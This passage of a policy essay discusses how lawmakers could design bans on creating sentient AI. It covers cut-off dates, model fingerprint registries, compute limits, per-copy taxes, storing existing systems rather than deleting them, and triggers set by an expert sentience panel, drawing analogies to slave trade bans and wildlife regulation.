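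To enforce the cut-off, a regulator would need to know which models existed on that date. Developers could register a digital fingerprint of each model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would prevent a company from presenting a later model as an old one, though even small updates would also show up as changes. The rule does not prevent a rush set off by rumours before the announcement. A government could set the cut-off at the date it first published the proposal, but companies that had relied on the existing law would have reason to complain.

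Freezing capacity during the notice period would limit how much developers could rush. Britain did something similar in 1806 when it kept most new ships out of the slave trade. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) reviews more drastic measures against dangerous AI, including strict limits on the computing power used for training and a worldwide pause in making new AI chips. A pause in chipmaking would affect hospitals and weather forecasters as well as AI developers, and it would not stop a developer from moving its existing chips to training. Limiting the computing power for each training run would address the rush more directly. Both measures would need inspections and would do little about a model that was nearly finished.

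Covering existing systems removes more of the incentive to rush, as the training example shows, but people and businesses would lose services they depended on, and their objections could delay or defeat the law. Governments would also need a way to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a long moratorium in which low-risk systems could keep running, perhaps on chips designed to run models but not train them. Such chips could help enforce a training ban, but they would not help enforce a ban on sentient AI if the copies running on them were the sentient systems.

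If existing systems were sentient, switching them off might harm them. A law could require developers to store the files instead of deleting them, so that people could run the systems again once they knew more. It is unclear whether a stored system loses anything by waiting. Slave trade bans left slavery legal for people already in the territory, and a ban on creating sentient AI that ignored existing systems would similarly leave those systems unprotected, if they have interests to protect.

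Bradley and Saad's tax could be a compromise. In the example, each copy earns $10,000 a year, and a yearly tax of just over $8,000 per copy would make hurrying unprofitable while letting the developer run models it already had. The tax would have to apply to use, because a single tax on creation would cost little per copy. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* warns that such taxes could drive users to open-source systems, whose files anyone can download and run. A developer could also put its model beyond the reach of a later ban by publishing it during the notice period. Any restriction on running copies would therefore need to limit the release of model files from the day it is announced.

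Instead of setting a date, lawmakers could also have a ban start when an independent panel found that a type of system met specified signs of sentience. Britain already has an Animal Sentience Committee that examines how government policy affects animals, though it does not decide when bans begin. Developers would not all face the same final month, but they would follow the panel's work and might hurry once a finding looked likely. The evidence might also come after companies had created many of the systems the ban was supposed to prevent.

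A trigger would give developers a reason to change the evidence. Owners of pine forest in North Carolina cut down trees before woodpeckers could move in, because the birds' presence would have led to restrictions. An AI developer could train a model not to claim that it had feelings, and some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies to suppress such claims. But if the signs used for the trigger reflected real causes of suffering, avoiding them would be a good result. On Metzinger's account, a system that did not identify with its own bad states could not suffer, so a company that designed its models that way to escape the ban would also prevent the harm. A panel would need to examine how a system works inside, because the system's statements about itself would be the easiest evidence to change.
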